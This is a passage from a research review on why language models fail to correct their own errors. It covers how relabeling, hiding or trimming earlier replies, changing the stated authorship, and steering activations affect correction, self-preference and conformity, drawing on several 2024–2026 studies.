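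Trained models can recognise planted errors far more often than natural ones, even when the planted errors are made to look natural. Wu and colleagues trained their models on artificial errors that imitated the mistakes small models make in multiplication and Sudoku. Given enough samples, the program that inserted these errors reproduced, character for character, 95% to 99% of the multiplication errors they had collected from the small models. On Sudoku, a trained Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of natural ones, which came from a version of the same model trained on clean solutions. For Gemma 3 on multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%.

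So the wording of an error matters less than where it occurs. When a model writes 106,252 instead of 96,252, something about the digits in that particular sum makes the wrong result likely, and it may be just as likely when the model checks the sum. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of the failures it repeated the original wrong step.

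*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that this gets worse as models improve, because stronger models no longer make shallow errors and the errors that remain are deeper and harder to correct. In its tests, weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. If the hypothesis is right, the gap between planted and natural errors should be wider for stronger models, and tests with planted errors will overstate the benefit of relabeling most for the strongest models.

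### Why models let their own errors stand

Self-Correction Bench attributes models' difficulty in correcting their own mistakes to their training data. Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it on example answers and on human preferences between answers. People prefer polished answers, so the model sees few turns in which the assistant makes a mistake and then corrects it. Because a model learns to continue text in the ways it has seen, it mostly follows a mistake in its own turn with more text that agrees with the mistake.

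One test of this explanation was to add the missing examples. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0% on average. On the school problems, the blind spot fell from 97.1% to 34.7%. More than 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, so the model had apparently learned a general habit of correcting itself.

Part of that reduction comes from a fall in the denominator, the share of external errors the model corrects. On the school problems, fine-tuning raised the correction rate for internal errors from 1.9% to 36.3%, which is the result that matters, but it also lowered the rate for external errors from 65.2% to 55.6%. Had the external rate stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 44%. The improvement was also measured on planted errors, and it may not carry over to natural ones any better than Wu and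 colleagues' did, although their training data was much narrower, with one fixed phrase announcing every mistake.

Thinking models had small blind spots, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. Qwen3-14B corrected an average of 11.7% of internal errors across the three parts of the benchmark without thinking and 84.3% with it, using the same weights. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that thinking protected the Qwen3 models on the running-total task.

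Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn and letting the model continue worked about as well as moving the error to another role. It reduced the average blind spot of the 14 models without thinking by 89.3%. Their correction rate on the school problems rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, compared with 88.1% when the error was external. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Thinking models often produce such words unprompted. QwQ-32B, for example, began its continuation with "Wait" on 77% of the harder problems.

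"Wait" leaves the error under the model's own label, so it is an alternative to relabeling. To use it, a developer must be able to write into the model's turn, which some commercial services do not allow. Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so the benchmark can't measure how often either remedy would make a model abandon a correct answer.

### A direction for the conversational role

Changing a role label changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. The study behind the benchmark result compared the activations for the same error in the two roles and extracted a direction that separates them. Then, without changing the text, it pushed the activations along this direction, towards the external state, while the model processed an error in its own turn.

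With a moderate push, Llama-3.1-8B's correction rate on the school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A push of equal size in a random direction left it at 1.9%, and a push in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 19.0% to 31.4%, and to 60.8% with a stronger push. A direction extracted from the school problems also worked on the other two parts of the benchmark. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on the trivial questions, where its blind spot was already small and the effect was hard to distinguish from the controls. Under the strongest push, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as it would when replying to a user.

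This is good evidence that the internal representation of the role affects correction in these two models. But it explains only part of the gap between internal and external errors, since the moderate push recovered well under half of it. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), writing style can also outweigh role labels in a model's internal representation of the speaker. A model's own prose may therefore keep some of its effect after it is moved to the user's turn.

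*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of the blind spot that contradicts itself in two places. In the theory, a word such as "Wait" works if its effect exceeds a certain threshold, but the condition derived in the proof is that the effect must stay below it. The theory also predicts a blind spot exactly when a small disturbance fails to die out as the model generates text, but the calculation for "Wait" assumes a disturbance that dies out, in which case the theory predicts no blind spot.

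### One false claim under several labels

Self-Correction Bench compares only two roles, and moving text between them also changes whether the model continues its own turn or starts a new one. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares more labels and has the model start a new turn each time.

The researchers let a model solve a problem, then inserted a false claim into its reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, as though the model had written it. After the model continued for two more turns, they kept only the problems on which it had failed to correct the claim, and asked it to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result. In the baseline condition, the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. The other four conditions added a word-for-word copy elsewhere in the context, either as a user message, a user message beginning with "Wait", the output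 of a calculator tool, or a system message tagged as memory. Because the original claim stayed in place, the experiment does not strictly move the text but adds a relabeled copy.

The outcome measure was explicit correction, which requires the model to point to the false claim and reject it. A language model judged the responses, and a second judge agreed with it on 92.5% of a sample of 200. The table gives the rates for some of the 12 combinations of model and task, each with 30 problems. The ordering puzzles ask who outranks whom among five entities.

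| Model and task | Own reasoning only (%) | Copy in user message (%) | Copy in tool output (%) | Copy in memory block (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0.0 | 60.0 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | 80.0 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | 93.3 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
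| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7 | 93.3 | 80.0 | 93.3 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one label gave a statistically significant gain, and the largest gain in each of these ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the ten remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other two combinations had high baselines, which left less room for improvement. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model tested separately, named the false claim in all 57 trials, whatever the label.

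No label worked best on every task. The memory block worked best on most of the arithmetic, and the user's message worked best on the ordering puzzles. Chen and colleagues suggest that a label works best when the claim is something that normally appears under it, though they did not test this. One apparent result is explained by Gemma 3's chat format, which has no system or tool role, so the "memory" copy reached the model as a user's message and the "tool" copy did not reach it at all.

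Adding "Wait" to the user's message did not improve on the plain message, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the change of role prompts the correction and the word is incidental. But they tried "Wait" only in the user's turn, where the role had already changed. In Self-Correction Bench, "Wait" prompted corrections in the model's own turn. The two results are compatible if either the word or the change of role is enough to prompt a correction.

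### Repetition, wrappers and warnings

Any copy of the false claim draws attention to it, whatever its label. To test whether this explained the gain, Chen and colleagues placed the second copy in the model's own reasoning, just as late in the context as the memory block. On arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B's rate of explicit correction rose only from 16.7% to 23.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate was 70.0% with the copy in the memory block, so repetition and recency account for little of the gain.

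They also varied how the copy was set apart from the surrounding text:

| How the copy was presented | Explicit correction (%) |
|---|---|
| No copy | 16.7 |
| In bare brackets | 33.3 |
| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7 |
| Between meaningless tags, with no role label | 40.0 |
| In a system message tagged as memory | 70.0 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the last step, from 40% to 70%, to the role, but that step also changes the tag from a meaningless one to the word "memory". In another test they kept the system role and varied only the tag. A nonsense word gave 30.0%, "note" 50.0%, "context" 53.3%, "retrieved" 63.3% and "memory" 70.0%. With a nonsense tag, the system role did no better than a pair of brackets with no role. Much of the 30-point step must therefore come from the word "memory", or from the word and the role together.

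Warning the model about its own reasoning did little or made things worse. When Chen and colleagues replaced the request for an audit with a statement that the earlier thoughts might contain errors, explicit correction fell to 3.3%. When they warned that the arithmetic might be wrong, it fell to zero. Telling the model to restate its intermediate results and then verify them gave 23.3%. They argue that a general warning spreads the model's attention over every step. But the scores may be low simply because the warnings, at least in the short form the paper gives, didn't tell the model to name any wrong result, as the original request did. A model that heeded the warning and recomputed everything without mentioning the error would still score zero.

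The wording of the request matters even when it does ask for names. Across five versions with the same meaning, the gain from the memory block on these problems ranged from 6.7 to 53.3 points. The smallest gain came with a version that told the model to point out any wrong value by name, which raised the baseline to 33.3%. Four of the five gains were significant, so the effect does not depend on one particular wording, but its size varies too much for a single percentage to describe it well.

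### Naming the error and fixing the answer

The large gains in explicit correction came with little improvement in the final answers. With the false claim only in its own reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B pointed it out on just 16.7% of the arithmetic problems but answered 76.7% correctly, because it worked out the correct value without mentioning the error. With the memory block, it answered 80.0% correctly.

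Llama-3.3-70B's results on the two measures moved in opposite directions. With the copy in the tool output, it named the false claim 3.3% of the time and answered 86.7% of the problems correctly. With the memory block, it named the claim 86.7% of the time but answered only 56.7% correctly, compared with 70.0% at baseline. None of the differences in final answers was significant, though with 30 problems per condition, only a large difference would have been. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that openly commits to a replacement value sometimes picks a wrong one.

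In Self-Correction Bench, which scores whether the model reaches the right answer, the role made a large difference. Differences in setup could explain this. In the benchmark's school problems, the planted solution already ends in a wrong final answer, and nobody asks the model to check it. Chen and colleagues insert a single false step into the model's own reasoning and ask for an audit under every label. The request alone may be enough to make the model recompute, in which case relabeling would do little to improve the answer.

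Explicit correction is still useful when an agent passes its reasoning to another program or keeps a log that people read, because an unflagged false value can cause trouble later even if the answer is right. But the measure puts methods that correct silently at a disadvantage. On the same arithmetic problems, Chain-of-Verification, Dhuliawala and colleagues' method of asking separate check questions, scored 10.0% with Qwen2.5-72B, while the memory block scored 80.0% in that batch. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Chain-of-Verification reached correct answers without naming the wrong step.

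### A missing handle or a change of role

Chen and colleagues believe that models lack addressability, the ability to treat a claim in their own reasoning as a separate object that they can name and reject. A model can check the claim, and often does, but it has no practised way of referring to a single line of its own reasoning. When the claim is copied under a label such as "memory", the model can write that the memory contains a certain value and that the value is wrong.

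The wrapper results support this, because even bare brackets doubled the rate without a change of role. The effect of the tag also supports it, since "memory" gives the model a convenient noun and a nonsense word doesn't. A plain role effect, in which any label other than the model's own makes it more critical, fits these results less well. It also doesn't explain why the tool label barely helped Llama with arithmetic.

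However, addressability nearly restates the outcome measure. The judge counts a response only if it names the false claim, and a copy with a name attached is easier to name. The model would therefore name the claim more often even if it were no more critical of it than before, and the flat results for final answers are consistent with that. The researchers also looked for a trace of the effect in the model's internal states, but a simple classifier trained on the final-layer representations could not predict which individual errors the model would correct.

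The steering experiment on Self-Correction Bench, by contrast, suggests that the role itself matters. The text stayed in the model's turn, with no copy and no tag, so the model had no new object to name. Shifting the model's internal representation of the role still made it correct more answers. The role probably influences whether a model without thinking corrects a wrong answer in its own turn, and the handle probably accounts for much of the extra naming in Chen and colleagues' experiment. They propose an experiment that could help separate the two effects by tagging a claim inside the model's own reasoning and referring to the tag in the audit request. This would give the model a handle without changing the role.

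### Someone has to find the error first

In their experiment, Chen and colleagues knew which claim was false because they had inserted it. A developer who wants to relabel a single wrong step in a long run has to find it first, which is often the hard part. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without feedback on what to fix, using RefineBench, which measures how well models improve their answers over several rounds. Without feedback, the models made little progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1%. With feedback, commercial models and large open-weight ones reached nearly perfect answers within five rounds.

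Chen and colleagues propose a separate detector to flag suspicious claims, such as those on which repeated attempts disagree. Relabeling those claims would then prompt the model to deal with them. The detector will sometimes flag a correct claim, and they did not measure how often the model would then reject it. They expect such rejections to be rare because models seldom adopted false claims from outside. But a model that is too suspicious of outside claims would also seldom adopt false ones, and it would reject true ones as well.

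They also selected only problems on which the model had already let the false claim pass, so the percentage gains apply to that group and don't measure how often agents get into such a state. With relabeling of a whole answer, as in Self-Correction Bench or Khullar and colleagues' new-context setting, nobody has to locate the error beforehand, but the model has to find it.

The role in which the text appears may matter much less once someone has found the error and written a correction. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, collected 85 drafts in which a model had broken a simple requirement, such as writing everything in capitals. A program confirmed that each draft broke the requirement and that a proposed edit fixed it. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the conversation where it had written the draft,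 and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation. The drafts were on-policy, unlike those in most work on relabeling.

The writers rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the outsiders rejected 20.4%. The difference was compatible with no effect, and in 38 of the 39 cases where a writer refused, it cited a flaw in the edit. One model objected, for example, that adding the required name would spoil a limerick's rhyme scheme. The comparison is imperfect because the outsiders were different models, and some were far stricter than others. Guey and Bougault also can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, and they tested only mid-tier models. Still, the result suggests that in their own turn, models lack a prompt to look for errors more than a willingness to accept corrections.

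### When the model is told to trust the label

Relabeling text can also lead a model to accept a false claim. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam and colleagues found that wrong answers also did harm when they were presented as the user's suggestions. In work by Pan and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, most chat models gave more weight to the user's assertions than to the assistant's. Moving an error to the user's turn might thus replace self-conditioning with deference to the user.

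Chen and colleagues tested for this on problems the models had solved correctly. They added a false claim as a user's message, a tool output or a memory block, again with a neutral request to audit. The models adopted the claim in their final answers on at most one in 30 problems (3.3%), no more often than they gave the same wrong answer unprompted. When the claim was in Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning, the model adopted it on 83.3% of the arithmetic problems.

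Adoption of the false claim rose from 3.3% to 70% when they kept it in the memory block but told the model to treat the memory as true and not to verify it. Telling the model to verify the memory before using it left the rate at 3.3%, so the model was evidently already checking the memory under the neutral request.

This test covered one model and 30 arithmetic problems, but it is relevant to any agent that keeps memory notes. The label that most helped models reject a false value in arithmetic gave almost no protection once it came with an assurance that the text under it was reliable. Developers may have good reasons to include such an assurance, since an agent that re-derives every saved fact gains little from saving it. But if an agent's standing instructions are to rely on its notes, it may give a mistake in them more weight than it did in the original conversation.

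## Hiding the earlier answer or changing its stated author

Moving a model's earlier answer to another role leaves its full text in the context. A developer can instead keep the roles unchanged and delete the answer, so that the model has to produce a new one. The developer can also keep the answer and add a sentence to the prompt that names a different author, or reword the answer so that the model no longer recognises it as its own.

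### Answering again without the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had models reconsider their answers, which were either visible or hidden. Gemma 3 12B first answered 2,000 two-option questions, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3, and got about 75% right. In a second turn, the researchers gave it advice from another language model and asked for a final answer.

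The adviser was fictional, and the prompt gave its accuracy as anything from 50% to 100%. Its advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The first answer stayed visible in the model's turn in half of the conditions and was replaced with "xx" in the rest.

The final answer differed from the first 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview showed it too. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025), which covers 19 models, also reports that models may judge in favour of their earlier choices.

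The paper calls a different final answer a "change of mind", which is a loose description when the first answer is hidden. With no advice and no visible first answer, the model is making a second attempt at the question more than revising its answer, and some second answers will differ by chance. GPT-4o gave a different answer in 35.2% of such cases, compared with 0.7% when it could see its first answer.

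Kumaran and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the gap. One was that the model copied whatever answer it saw. They gave it a trivial task, picking the even number out of two, and in some runs replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model switched away from the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but from its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so its choice still depended on the question.

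The other explanation was that text in the context outweighs knowledge from training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the context along with the first answer. Answers still changed less often when the first answer was visible (17.2% of cases) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

### Whether the second answer was better

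Changing more answers helps only if the changes improve accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues do not report final accuracy, but their figures show that it fell in one condition. When the advice opposed a hidden first answer, Gemma 3 12B changed 85.0% of its answers. If 75 of every 100 first answers were right, only 25 were wrong, so at least 60 of the 85 changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Final accuracy was therefore at most about 40%.

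This drop reflects the advice more than the hiding of the first answer. The fictitious adviser opposed right and wrong answers alike, but the prompt described it as accurate, so a model that trusted it was bound to do badly. When the first answer was visible, the model changed 39.2% of its answers under the same advice, but that figure doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

When the model gets no advice, there is no obvious reason to expect that hiding its first answer will improve the second. The model has the same knowledge both times, so the second answer should be right about as often as the first. Hiding the first answer keeps a wrong one from misleading the model, but it also removes the help of a right one. It should help mainly when the second attempt has something the first lacked, such as a tool, a new document or more time to reason.

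The paper's data on confidence give a fuller picture. Kumaran and colleagues calculated the model's confidence in its first answer from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, before and after the advice. They compared the result with Bayes' rule, which prescribes how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. For example, suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should then fall to

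(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The table shows how far Gemma 3 12B's final confidence was from the prescribed value, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean overconfidence in the first answer.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees with the first answer | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Opposes the first answer | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Without advice, hiding the answer removed the overconfidence almost completely. With opposing advice, hiding it made the model's confidence less accurate, because the model overreacted to criticism. Its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, and a visible first answer happened to counteract this. Seeing its answer protected GPT-4o much less. It gave in to opposing advice 83.8% of the time with the answer visible and 87.9% with it hidden. A developer who hides a model's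 earlier answer should therefore be careful about what else the model reads, since an unreliable objection may do more damage than the old answer.

### Crediting the answer to another author

In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the original answer came from another language model of similar size, whose accuracy was unknown. The bias disappeared, and the final answer differed from the original in 33.2% of cases when the original was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference well within chance. The new wording was in the user's second message, and the answer apparently stayed in the model's own turn. If so, one sentence about the answer's source cancelled the effect of its being in that turn.

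In a much larger experiment, the stated author had only a slight effect. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave models a proposed answer and varied only the first line of the prompt, which credited the answer to the model itself, credited it to another assistant, or left the author unnamed. Across 40 model versions, the same text scored an average of 0.105 points higher on a seven-point reliability scale when credited to the model itself than when credited to another assistant (95% interval 0.06 to 0.16).

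If a model rates in whole points, this is equivalent to adding one point to about one rating in ten. Both labels seem to have contributed to the shift. Compared with leaving the author unnamed, labelling work as the model's own raised ratings by 0.058 points and labelling it as another model's lowered them by 0.047, though the second figure could be due to chance.

Satla and Nagaraj also tested whether the label affected correction. They gave models wrong answers and asked for a final choice. After they removed unusable replies and matched the prompts, 34 versions remained, with about 1,000 replies under each label. The models corrected every wrong answer under both labels.

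This result doesn't show that the label has no effect on correction. Suppose a model corrects an answer whenever it puts the chance of an error above 50%, and the "own" label lowers its estimate by five percentage points. For an obvious error, the estimate might drop from 99% to 94%, and the model would still correct it. The label changes the outcome only for errors that the model would otherwise rate between 50% and 55%. If the test contains only obvious errors, the model scores 100% with or without a label effect.

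The usual way to estimate uncertainty, by resampling the data and checking how much the result varies, also fails here. When every observed difference is zero, every new sample gives zero too, and the confidence interval would suggest perfect certainty. Satla and Nagaraj therefore give no interval, and note that equal correction in these cases does not establish equal correction on new tasks. Measuring the effect would require errors that models correct perhaps half the time.

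### Removing names from a debate

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again, and a majority vote decides the final answer. The prompt normally identifies each agent's own earlier answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed this information and listed all the answers as opinions from agents.

They looked at cases in which an agent and its one peer had disagreed. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the agent adopted the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeated its own. To interpret the gap between them, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. Reading an answer adds to its weight, and the agent then picks each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. Write a for the weights before reading, w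 for the added weights and A for the new total. Then

conformity − obstinacy = [(a_peer − a_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] / A

For instance, an agent might give each of two answers a weight of 3, then add 2 for the peer's answer and 1 for its own. It would adopt the peer's answer with probability 5/9 and keep its own with probability 4/9. The difference of 1/9 comes entirely from the extra weight it gives to the peer. Among copies of one model, neither side has better reasons on average, so the first bracket should average to zero. Any remaining gap would then reflect who gave the answer.

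With the labels in place, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements on a set of professional medicine questions and kept its own in 19.2%. Without the labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%. The labels shifted agents toward the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. In debates, most of these models therefore gave their own answers too little weight, the opposite of what one would expect from a model biased toward its earlier output.

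In one of the paper's examples, an agent had correctly diagnosed a baby's diarrhoea as a temporary lactase deficiency. It went through the case again and reached the same diagnosis, but then switched to another agent's answer, fructose intolerance, because that agent disagreed. Without labels showing which agent gave each answer, it compared the two arguments and kept the correct diagnosis.

The labels may not be the only cause of the gap, because the two prompts differed in other ways. The standard prompt always put the agent's own answer first, whereas the anonymous prompt put the answers in random order. If a model tends to follow the last opinion it reads, random order alone would shrink the gap. The standard prompt also asked for an updated response "based on the following other agents' opinions", which can sound like an instruction to move toward them, while the anonymous prompt asked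 the agent to consider both answers. Removing the labels also didn't always eliminate the gap. On the medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B's gap went from 0.151 to −0.157, which is about the same size in the opposite direction.

Anonymity made agents less likely to abandon right answers, but also somewhat less likely to accept corrections. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate at which agents abandoned a right answer when the peer had a wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate at which they replaced a wrong answer when the peer had the right one fell by 14.9%. Copies of one model should face these two situations about equally often, so anonymity is a net gain unless corrections were more than four times as common as lost right answers without it.

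Names can also carry useful information, such as which participant is an expert. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different professions, anonymity reduced agreement with the "doctor" on medical questions from 52% to 35%. Little was lost, because the "doctor" was the same model with a different instruction, and agents had agreed even more often with a generic assistant (64%). But in a debate between models with different abilities, hiding the names could remove a good reason to defer.

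### Recognition by style

Deleting the author's name is not enough if a model can recognise its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied this with news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They distinguished self-recognition (the ability to tell one's own text from text by people or other models) from self-preference (the tendency to rate one's own text higher). GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy without special training. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after training on 500 examples.

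The more accurately a version of a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but the training could have changed something else that affects both. To check for this, Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models fell on the same line. The researchers describe the result as evidence for a causal link, not proof. They had no independent measure of summary quality, so some of the preference may have been deserved.

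Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested disguising authorship, a proposed countermeasure to self-preference, on questions with known answers. Each model read a long passage, chose one of four options and gave a short reason. Each model then acted as a judge, which saw the passage, its own answer and another model's, and picked the better answer. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right, and discarded verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the answers. They call it harmful self-preference when a judge picks its own wrong answer over the other model's right one.

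To disguise the judge's own answer, a separate model replaced two words in it with synonyms. Human readers found no difference in quality between the original and edited versions, and the same edits affected judges much less when neither answer was their own. The table gives the results for four of the nine judges. Overall accuracy also includes the pairs in which the judge's own answer was correct.

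| Judge | Recognises own answer, before and after (%) | Accuracy when own answer is wrong, before and after (%) | Change in overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.3, 7.1 | 26.8, 33.5 | −0.26 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.0, 65.9 | 28.8, 32.2 | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.2, 72.9 | 28.3, 31.4 | +2.33 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2, 42.8 | 60.6, 63.9 | +0.05 |

The judges became three to seven points more accurate when their own answer was wrong. Weaker self-recognition may not explain the gain, because recognition fell by only one to three points, and the judge that gained most, Mistral-Small-24B, had hardly ever recognised its own answers beforehand.

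Accuracy on these pairs is also a one-sided measure, since anything that makes a judge favour the other answer will raise it. Overall accuracy is the fairer test, and it rose by only about 0.8% on average, improving for six of the nine judges and falling for three. The changes ranged from a gain of 5.35% for the small Llama-3.1-8B to a loss of 2.80% for DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger judges, which had shown marked harmful self-preference.

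These edits are riskier with a strong judge because its own answer is usually the better one. DeepSeek-V3 had the better answer in 66% of its pairs, though it picked its own answer in 73%. An edit that makes it doubt its own answer can therefore hurt in about 66 pairs out of 100 and help in only 34. To break even, the edit must be about twice as likely to change the verdict when DeepSeek-V3's answer is worse as when it is better.

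Mahbub and Feng then tried a more thorough disguise, in which the judge rewrote the other model's answer in its own style. They expected this to reduce self-preference further, but recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. They suggest that the judge had only the content to go on, so it chose the answer it agreed with. If the judge misread the passage when it answered the question, it will still favor its own wrong answer, whatever style the answers are written in.

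### Why a sentence can matter less than a position

A statement about authorship had little effect on ratings in Satla and Nagaraj's experiment. Khullar and colleagues found that it mattered far less than whether a patch was in the model's own turn. One reason may be that such a statement gives little information about quality. If two models are about equally good, knowing which of them wrote an answer hardly changes the chance that it is right. The model can also judge the text itself, and changing the stated author doesn't change any errors in it.

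An answer in the model's own turn has a more direct influence, because training has taught the model to continue its own turns consistently. This influence doesn't depend on any belief about the author's reliability. That would explain why telling a model that it wrote a text shown in the user's turn has so little effect. The model is told who wrote the text, but the text still isn't in its own turn. Chen and colleagues' experiments with role labels also fit this account, although the labels changed what models said about an error more than they changed the models' answers.

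Kumaran and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the other results, because a single sentence about authorship removed the whole bias. But the answer in their experiment was one letter with no reasoning, on a question the model was often unsure about. The answer's source was one of the few things the model could use to judge it. The sentence also contradicted the role label, whereas the original wording ("your original answer") had reinforced it. A statement about authorship may therefore cancel a commitment that the conversation implies, even if it can't create one.

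The form of the question also matters, because a shift of a tenth of a point barely changes a rating but can decide a choice between two texts that a model considers equally good. This may be why Panickssery and colleagues saw larger effects when they told models which summary was whose. On one of their two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary was labelled with their own name, so swapping the labels reversed their preference. On the other set, and for Llama 2 on both, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

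If this account is right, a model should rate a patch in its own turn more accurately when told that someone else wrote it. Khullar and colleagues varied the stated author only for patches in the user's turn, where the model had no commitment to the patch that a change of author could cancel.

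## Clearing, trimming or summarising the history

After fifty turns, an agent has fifty of its own replies in its context, and it may continue a mistake or a habit from any of them. Hiding one reply does little, so developers have tried remedies that act on the whole history.

### Ways to shorten a history

The simplest method is a sliding window, which keeps only the original instructions and the last N exchanges. Another method keeps all the user's messages but deletes the model's replies, usually leaving a placeholder so that the turns still alternate.

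The software can replace a reply with a one-sentence summary instead of deleting it. Compaction replaces the whole history with one summary, which the same model usually writes. In a full restart, the agent or a person writes a handover file that states the task, what is finished and what remains. A new session then reads only that file and the current state of the project.

A sliding window drops text by a fixed rule, so the model's judgement does not affect what is kept, but the rule may discard something important. A summary or handover file can keep an important detail from much earlier if its writer recognises that the detail matters and reports it correctly.

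All of these methods clear only the conversation. If the agent has already written a faulty line into a program, the line is still there after the reset.

### A sliding window on the running total

Sinha and colleagues tried a sliding window with Gemma3 12B on their running-total task. The shorter they made the window, the longer the model kept updating the total correctly.

They reasoned that a short window shows the model fewer of its own mistakes. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a window of 50 turns has a 92% chance of containing at least one wrong answer, while a window of five turns has a 23% chance. Shortening the context also helps in itself, so this test can't show how much of the gain came from removing errors.

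Sampling several answers at each turn and taking the most common one improved Gemma3 12B's results only slightly. This is expected if the history is the problem, because every sample is generated from the same history and voting can't remove a bias they all share.

The running total suits a sliding window unusually well because the task is Markovian, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one. To compute the next total, the model needs only the last total, the new word and the dictionary, which stays in the prompt. An agent repairing a program, by contrast, may need a requirement that the user mentioned eighty turns ago. Sinha and colleagues say that a fixed window works only for tasks without such long-range dependencies.

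Even on the running-total task, the window keeps the latest answer, right or wrong, so it makes new errors less likely but doesn't correct earlier ones.

### Conversations that start with a guess

Models often make their first mistake because the user explains a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the complete instructions for 600 tasks into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one task, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later turns, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours. It should then replace that answer with five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

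Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower when the instruction was split over several turns than when the model received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single list reached 95.1% of their full-instruction performance, so splitting the instruction into pieces does not by itself explain the drop.

The models lost consistency more than ability. Their score in the best tenth of runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models proposed complete solutions too early, assumed the missing details, and then relied on those attempts after the user had supplied the real ones. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated in much the same way.

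Restating the user's information only partly helped. When a final message repeated every piece, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. It scored 90.9% when given the same pieces in a new conversation, even though the old conversation had allowed it more attempts at the answer.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested more directly whether a model's own replies caused the loss of accuracy. They ran four models on 103 of Laban and colleagues' arithmetic problems, once with the full history and once with a placeholder in place of each earlier reply. Removing the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. When a model got a problem right only without its earlier replies, those replies had often misled it. In one case, a made-up detail spread through several turns, and in another, flawed reasoning led the model to answer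 that the problem was impossible.

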